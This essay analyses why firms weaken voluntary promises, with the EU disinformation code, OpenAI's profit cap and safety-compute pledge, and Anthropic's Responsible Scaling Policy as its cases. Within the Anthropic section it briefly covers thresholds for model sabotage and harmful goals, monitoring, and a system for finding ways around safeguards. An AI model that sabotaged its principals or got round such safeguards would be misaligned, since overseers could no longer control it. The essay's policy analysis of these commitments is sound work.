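The totals exaggerate the retreat in one respect. The detailed tables in Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) show that TikTok and Google's advertising service each dropped 24 measures on political advertising. Both said the measures no longer applied because they did not allow such advertising. These measures account for more than half of TikTok's reduction. The explanation is reasonable, but a ban also has to be enforced, and politicians in Romania had got around TikTok's.

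In one respect, the totals understate the companies' retreat, because they mostly kept measures about running the code, such as reporting and attending task force meetings. These made up 42 percent of the average service's commitments in 2022 and 53 percent in 2025. Measures supporting fact-checkers fell by 64 percent. Every company also abandoned the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data.

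TikTok kept its remaining promises to fact-checkers "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". This is a competitor clause, which lets a firm relax its own rules if a rival proceeds without similar ones. TikTok's promise therefore depends largely on Meta's, and Meta had warned that it would keep under review whether the chapter on fact-checking still suited Facebook and Instagram.

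### The companies' reasons

Google told the Commission that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search and YouTube, and that it offered users other ways to judge accuracy, which it did not list in its submission. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, argued that the measures were out of proportion to its risks. In its risk assessment the year before, LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation as high and cited work with outside fact-checkers as one of its protections. Microsoft objected that its search engine, Bing, did not host users' content, but it had helped negotiate provisions in the code written specifically for search engines.

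On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He called the recent election a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system X already used, in which volunteers write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful.

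Google later made a similar argument in a September 2025 letter to the US House Judiciary Committee. It wrote that YouTube would not "empower fact-checkers to take action on or label content", and that Google had long worried about the DSA's effect on freedom of expression. *The Great Retreat* (2026), a review by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), contrasts this letter with Google's earlier statement that it was "long aligned with the broad goals of the DSA".

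Some evidence supports the worry about free expression. TikTok mostly responds to false claims by removing videos rather than adding context. In the first half of 2025, 83 percent of EU appeals against removals under TikTok's election rules succeeded. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not mean that TikTok was wrong about most removals, but it was often wrong. A voluntary code can also put pressure on lawful speech that legislators would hesitate to restrict openly. EFCSN replies that its members oppose removals and want platforms to add labels and context instead.

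The evidence that fact-checking works comes mostly from its supporters, some of whom the platforms pay. Meta reported that users in EU countries abandoned between 53 and 66 percent of attempts to share a labelled post after seeing the warning. That figure would be more useful alongside the rate at which users abandon attempts to share unlabelled posts. EFCSN also cites an academic study that found Meta's programme reduced the reach of misinformation and made users more likely to delete posts that fact-checkers had rated.

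Community Notes have a weaker record so far. On X, fewer than 10 percent of proposed notes become visible, and many appear too late to matter. Meta said that about 900 notes had appeared in the first six months of its American programme, while over a similar period it put fact-checking labels on around 35 million Facebook posts in the EU. Part of the gap arises because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of a claim. Doubts about fact-checking would justify replacing it with something that had done better in tests, but Meta had no such evidence for Community Notes.

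### Cost, politics or audits

Money seems the least likely explanation. LinkedIn's fact-checkers reviewed only 106 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, down from 252 in its first report under the code. According to EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), YouTube had never taken any real steps to meet its fact-checking commitments. Neither company could save much by abandoning work it hardly did. Demoting false posts might cost a platform more than paying fact-checkers, because such posts attract attention. Researchers led by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found that low-credibility accounts on YouTube received up to eight times as much engagement per follower as credible ones. But a platform that never demoted false posts did not bear this cost either.

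Politics explains more. Meta announced its change two weeks before Donald Trump took office. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably." But politics alone doesn't explain what happened in Europe, where Meta, which had attacked fact-checking most loudly, kept most of its commitments, while Microsoft, which had said little in public, dropped more than any other company. Meta may have judged that it had more to lose than Microsoft from a fight with the Commission, because it has far more users in Europe than Microsoft's LinkedIn does.

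The coming audits explain much of the remaining difference. Until 2025 a company could sign a commitment, ignore it and cite it as evidence of responsibility, much as some chemical companies had done with Responsible Care. An audit would have ended this. EFCSN observes that withdrawal would let YouTube avoid an audit of promises it had not kept. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that both terms were too vague. Microsoft's advertising service dropped a measure that allowed outside auditors to verify its reports. Meta, by contrast, ran a fact-checking programme in every EU country except Malta, so an audit posed much less risk to it.

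Adding one option to the earlier repeated-game example shows why checking whether a firm keeps its promise can lead the firm to withdraw it. Suppose again that a firm earns 10 a year by keeping its promise, 16 in a year when it breaks it unnoticed and 6 a year once caught, and that a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today. Suppose also that the firm can withdraw openly and earn 10.5 a year, because it saves the cost of complying and loses only a little goodwill. The table gives the total value of each choice in today's money.

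| Choice | One-in-four chance of detection each year | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 50 | 50 |
| Stay signed up and break it | 55 | 40 |
| Withdraw openly | 52.5 | 52.5 |

While detection is slow, the firm does best by staying in and breaking its promise. Once detection is certain, cheating becomes the worst choice, but the firm withdraws instead of complying. If open withdrawal earned only 9 a year, it would be worth 45, and the firm would keep its word. An audit therefore improves conduct only if leaving earns the firm less than complying. Any law built on rules that companies write or choose for themselves, including some recent laws on AI, has this weakness unless it also limits their freedom to weaken those rules.

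The DSA was supposed to discourage platforms from leaving the code, since a platform that rejects part of it has to show that it reduces the same risks in another way. But the law's duties are much vaguer than the code's. The code specified figures for a company to report on each commitment, while the law requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. A company that left the code replaced promises that an auditor could easily check with a duty whose meaning it could dispute. It also saved some money, because the law makes platforms pay for their own audits, so even a company that was keeping its promises had some reason to sign fewer of them.

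Google Search does not fit this explanation well. For years it had displayed fact-checks in a box beside search results, and it reported that European users saw them more than 120 million times in six months. Google dropped its commitments even though an auditor would have found real work to praise. In June 2025 it removed the box, saying that people did not commonly use it and it added little value. It also stopped funding several fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact in Britain, which had received more than £1 million from it the year before. Google seems to have wanted to leave fact-checking altogether, whether for political reasons or because it saw no benefit to its products.

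A firmer conclusion is difficult because the American political change and the EU's deadline came in the same month. The companies had also known since 2022 that the code was meant to become part of the law, and they still signed it. They may have expected to comply by then, or they may have wanted a good reputation in the meantime and planned to decide later whether to comply. In either case, a company could get credit for a promise for more than two years before outsiders could check whether the company had kept it.

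### Enforcement since July 2025

The code gained its new status on 1 July 2025, and companies published their first reports under it in March 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) still describes it as voluntary, but calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether platforms obey the law. Google and Microsoft continue to report as signatories, although neither now promises anything to fact-checkers.

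*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) assessed how far four companies had met the three main commitments on fact-checking, using the companies' own reports and a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. Microsoft's compliance was low on all three. Google and Meta complied partially with two and poorly with the third, on giving fact-checkers access to data, while TikTok complied partially with all three. Google and Microsoft had since abandoned these commitments, so their ratings describe what they did before leaving. The ratings also suggest that Meta, which stayed, had not performed much better than Google, although the fact-checkers surveyed generally rated their experience with both as good or fair.

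EFCSN was more favourable about Meta. It called the company's European programme a model for the industry, but also found that the number of Instagram posts with fact-checking labels had fallen from 2.2 million to 880,000 in six months without explanation. Outside Europe, Meta has continued to move away from fact-checkers. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta intends the notes to eventually replace fact-checking there, but that the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, thinks the two should work together.

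European pressure can still produce new promises quickly. On 30 July 2026 more than 70,000 migrants tried to reach Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast, after videos spread false claims that the border was open. Nearly 100 people died. Within two weeks Meta and TikTok had agreed to set up an emergency procedure with fact-checkers and to block or demote harmful posts voluntarily. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the agreement was not an order under the DSA, though the law was clearly in the background. Meta and TikTok were also the two companies that had kept commitments to fact-checkers, and they were holding daily talks with officials.

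The Commission has used its legal powers mainly on matters other than the commitments that companies dropped in 2025. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine in a case over how users report illegal content by promising a two-click procedure (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). In December the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (Digital Journal, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). EFCSN has urged the Commission to investigate whether the 2025 withdrawals broke the law, but American opposition makes such an investigation harder. In October 2026 the EU's diplomatic service was criticized for giving in to American pressure over a conference on disinformation (Euronews, *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation*, 2026). A company deciding whether to leave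 the code therefore has to consider both what the law allows the Commission to do and whether the Commission will risk a dispute with Washington to do it.

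## OpenAI's promises on investor profits and safety computing

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote its best-known promise into contracts, which made it much harder to change than a privacy policy. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing. In October of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019). Donations were unlikely to reach that scale, and a non-profit cannot pay investors a share of its profits.

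In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and limited what its backers could earn. Under the terms it announced (OpenAI, 2019), the non-profit's board controlled the new company, and investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their entire stake. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later rounds. Any returns beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI left room for changes by adding that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

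### What the cap could cost an investor

A first-round investor who put in $1 billion would have returns capped at $100 billion. If the investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $60 billion, the cap would make no difference. If it came to $500 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $400 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $500 billion.

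OpenAI therefore gave up almost nothing when it made the promise. The for-profit arm had about 100 employees, and the cap would restrict its first investors only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. TechCrunch reported at the time that some people worried the new OpenAI would be no different from other AI start-ups. In the repeated-game condition, the temptation to break the promise was close to zero in 2019 and would grow if the company succeeded.

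OpenAI loosened its cap on investor profits before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 200 times in four years and 600 times in ten.

### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at about $157 billion, the company proposed separating its business from its non-profit. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit would give up control, take a minority stake and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that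 the proposal did not mention the profit caps.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced a large investment in OpenAI in March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion of it depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring, and Sherwood News adds that the deadline was the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI that money, even though no investor was yet known to have reached a profit cap.

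But OpenAI could not simply rewrite the arrangement. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathleen Jennings began a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, but made clear that the profit caps would go.

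### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, an exchange of the old ownership claims for new ones, on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all of them now own ordinary stock, so their returns are not capped. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

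The table draws on the critics' comparison of the three arrangements.

| | 2019 structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Non-profit's board | Company's own board | Company's board, appointed by the non-profit |
| Profits above the caps | Non-profit | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Non-profit's ownership share | About 2% (reported) | 9–19% (estimated) | 26%, plus the warrant |
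| Decisions about AGI | Non-profit | Company | Company, subject to a safety veto |

OpenAI had to accept a list of conditions before the attorneys general agreed not to object. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to appoint or move a second Foundation director who would also not sit on that board.

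California's version is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone. It requires the company to publish an annual report on its mission and make senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The attorney general must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or ownership, or to a significant cut in the Foundation's own rights (California Attorney General, 2025). The notice requirement gives the attorney general no veto, but it leaves time to go to court.

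Merger regulators had left Google's and WhatsApp's privacy promises out of their approvals. The attorneys general used OpenAI's need for their consent to make its assurances about control and safety enforceable. Neither attorney general required a limit on investors' profits.

Observers disagree about how much the Foundation's control matters. Seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business.

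The non-profit's board had tried to exercise its authority at least once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Employees and investors took his side, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode contradicts Weissman's suggestion that the board never used its power, but it supports his doubt that the power matters much. The safety committee's right to halt a release could prove stronger, because the committee can use it without trying to replace management.

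### Did the non-profit gain or lose?

OpenAI argues that its non-profit, the Foundation, is far richer than before. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, calls it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and argues that it now has a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. Under the old terms, its ownership share was reportedly only about 2 percent, and its claim on profits above the caps would have paid nothing until investors' returns reached those caps.

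The critics reply that the claim above the caps was the valuable part. Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. If investors and employees could together take at most C under the caps, and the company ends up worth V, the non-profit would have received V − C once they had all reached their caps. It now receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

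V = C / 0.74.

Above that value, the non-profit would have done better under the caps, unless the warrant makes up the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so C is unknown. For illustration, the next table sets C at $2 trillion and leaves out the effect of any later share issue.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Non-profit's share under the caps | Non-profit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
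| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The Foundation gave up its claim on extraordinary returns in exchange for a larger share of ordinary ones. In the last row, the warrant would have to raise its holding from 26 to 80 percent to make up the loss. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the warrant would add, because the company has not published the number of shares involved, and PitchBook (2026) still listed the figure as undisclosed. Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, even though its safety committee may need to slow the company down.

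The caps existed for outcomes like a value of $10 trillion, far-fetched as that may seem. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. If that forecast was right, the non-profit gave up much more than it received.

OpenAI's best reply is that it might never have grown so large under the old terms, because investors would not have funded the growth. SoftBank's condition gives this some support, but less than it seems to, because an investor who can get better terms by insisting on them will do so even if the existing terms would have been acceptable.

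Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that this is not cash available for grants. The Chronicle describes a recent round of grants totaling $40.5 million. By 2026 the Foundation's share of the company had fallen to about 22.5 percent, but it was still worth about $190 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors set that March.

### Musk's lawsuit and the changes of 2026

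Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to undo the change in court. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves at the expense of a charity. He sought Altman's removal and up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

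The federal court in Oakland, California, dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury had taken less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*), and the judge adopted its finding. The jury answered only questions about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*). The court therefore left the recapitalisation in place without deciding whether OpenAI had wronged its charity. Musk said he would appeal.

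OpenAI also gave up part of its original plan for AGI. The 2019 structure put the non-profit in charge of governing AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft kept its access until 2032, including to AGI models. In April 2026 the two companies dropped the remaining clause that would have changed their agreement once OpenAI achieved AGI.

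In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which Altman later said would wait until 2027. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) said the company had few other places to find the "enormous capital" it needed. A listing would bring in shareholders who have agreed to put the mission ahead of their returns only on matters of safety and security.

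### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a second costly promise in a July 2023 blog post announcing a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the team. Computing power was the company's scarcest resource, because it needed the same chips to run ChatGPT and train new models.

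Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

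Altman replied to Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it. He gave no figure for the computing the team had received. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups, so outsiders had no separate budget to compare with the promise.

The wording gave OpenAI a partial defence, because the promise covered only computing secured by July 2023 and the company could have delivered most of it in the later years. But fixing the amount also made the promise easier to keep, because that amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing as it bought more chips. The reports rely on former and anonymous insiders, and only OpenAI's own records could show whether it kept the promise.

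No outsider had a right to see those records or to object when OpenAI closed the team. Staff could only resign and complain, which informed the public but did not restore the computing. To change its legal structure, by contrast, OpenAI had to spend a year satisfying two attorneys general. It abandoned its plan to end non-profit control and accepted conditions that a court can enforce.

The legal structure still did not preserve the profit cap, because almost everyone who had agreed to it gained from its removal. Investors and employees could keep more of the profits, and the company could raise more money. The public lost out, and its interests were left to the attorneys general and to directors who mostly sat on both boards. The cap would have been harder to remove if the profits above it had belonged to a separate charity and OpenAI had needed the consent of that charity's own directors.

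## Anthropic's promise to pause development

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised in September 2023 to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It made this promise in a policy that its own board could rewrite, whereas OpenAI had written its profit cap into contracts and had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from any AI company. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Once a model reached a set threshold, the company needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further. ASL-2 was for the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who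 has them run the model.

Anthropic had to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes the policy's similar wording that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment".

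Anthropic gave up little when it made the promise. Language models were then "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026). The company left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards. A pause would become expensive only once models were powerful enough to be dangerous, when they would probably also be very valuable.

### The competitor clause

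The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which Anthropic's own AI might help to prevent. Version 2 broadened this exception, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI.

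Under version 2, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, but its conduct had to pose a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would add little to the existing danger. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

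This turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition, but Anthropic still had to keep its promise until it identified a careless rival.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk of a model seriously helping someone make chemical or biological weapons was low. It had not established that any model could give such help. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

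Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like it. The classifiers needed work from many teams with other priorities, and they sometimes blocked harmless requests, so customers complained or asked for exemptions. Anthropic accepted these burdens before it had proof of danger, which is better evidence of restraint than the German cement makers' promise to keep improving at their usual pace. However, Anthropic itself calls the burdens "reasonable", and they were far smaller than the burden of a long pause.

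Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules as it approached ASL-3. It had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025, saying the requirement added unnecessary complexity. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal one. This is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month Anthropic had to meet it.

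Anthropic was fairly open about small failures. Its log of changes to the policy includes an October 2024 review, which found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

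### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which has no promise to pause development whenever safeguards lag behind. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all leading AI developers should do.

| Ability that a model might reach | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
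|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and share likely threats with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
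| Sabotaging a company that relies on the model | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Complete security research projects, log all critical development work and examine the model's behaviour | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the model's own goals |

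Anthropic's plans are firmest in the first row, where the safeguards already exist. In the last row, it promises activities rather than results. For instance, it promises to carry out ambitious research on security, but not to reach any particular level of security. The American chemical industry's code had the same weakness, because a company could adopt every required procedure and still pollute as much as before.

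Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold for AI research. Under the previous version, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals. The new policy has only the higher threshold in the table, which Anthropic defined as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

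Anthropic replaced the old promise with Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They cover its public models and any model used only inside the company that could pose significantly greater risks. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

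The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company also kept older governance rules, including an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches and a yearly outside check that it follows its procedures. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

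### Who has to prove what

The new policy keeps a clause about competitors but reverses it. The table compares what Anthropic would have to do under each policy if a model reached the AI research threshold before its safeguards were ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One is at the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to wait |
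| It cannot tell how careful they are | Must wait | No promise to wait |
| All those near the threshold have strong safeguards | Must wait | Must wait until it matches them |
| None is close to the threshold | Must wait | Must wait until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |

The second row matters most, because AI companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Under version 2, the company was still bound by its promise when it did not know, but under version 3.0 it is not. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic has entirely dropped its promise to wait, although it still promises to keep its existing safeguards.

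### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that its rivals would not stop. It said that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In terms of the repeated-game condition, Anthropic was arguing that a firm gains less by keeping its word when its rivals continue, and it counted lost influence over safety as well as lost profit.

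The danger is real, but Anthropic had foreseen it in 2023, when it wrote the first competitor clause. Anthropic also concedes in Version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a rival's carelessness rather than responding to it. That June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's fuller argument that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

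A second problem was ambiguous test results. Claude now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence to persuade governments and rivals, but it never got that evidence.

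Anthropic had also expected that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would be helping to impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it wrote, policymakers were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it.

Finally, Anthropic argued that some of the safeguards might be impossible without outside help. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because the recommendations that Anthropic moved out of its own commitments mostly call for level 4. Karnofsky makes the more modest claim that protecting models from state-backed thieves in the time available would have required a pause, possibly lasting years, or restrictions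 tight enough to have much the same effect. But Anthropic had made its promise for exactly this situation, in which models are ready before the safeguards are.

### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky also argues, in an unusual admission, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund point out that this incentive could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer has such severe consequences for the company.

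Anthropic's assessments of its own models left a lot of room for such pressure. According to its log, the company announced on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it changed the policy, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Nothing shows that the company reached the wrong answer, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. But the people making this subjective judgement worked for a company that would have had to do more if they had decided that the model might have crossed the threshold.

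Earlier voluntary pledges had a similar problem. Responsible Care members assessed their own progress, and Google stayed in the EU disinformation code but dropped YouTube's fact-checking commitments before the code's outside audits began. An outside inspector would have helped in both cases. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of an unfavourable finding, which makes it easier to report one honestly but also gives the report less effect.

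### What staff had told people

Many people who follow AI safety thought the old policy was binding, partly because Anthropic employees had told them so. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic in that community, said employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once rebuked a critic for doubting this, writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated plainly where the lines were, not that the company would never move them.

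Another employee, Drake Thomas, supports the new policy but concedes much of the complaint. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas wrote that much of the original text and many employees had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than Anthropic now holds. He thought this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself in that criticism. He also agreed that the policy had helped somewhat to recruit people who worried about AI. He rejected the charge that Anthropic had used the promise to put off stricter laws, and said the promise was meant to show that such rules could work so that governments would adopt them.

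Thomas also said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. For about a year, then, outsiders relied on a promise that staff were already discussing how to replace. Those discussions did not mean the company had decided to replace it, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before Anthropic announced it.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

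Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could formally keep the promise but use the competitor clause when it needed to, which would have tempted it to play down the danger from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they consider honesty about constraints better than a commitment nobody will follow.

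Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company would face an outcry if it broke a promise to pause, but may not if it reports a high risk and carries on. They worry less about this than some critics do because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Well-informed observers had therefore already discounted the original promise, which suggests that it had limited value.

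They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse. The AI Safety Index later recorded a wider retreat, though competition might have caused it anyway. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement for board approval before it released its most capable models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without clear thresholds that could halt development, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

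### Later versions and the delay of November 2026

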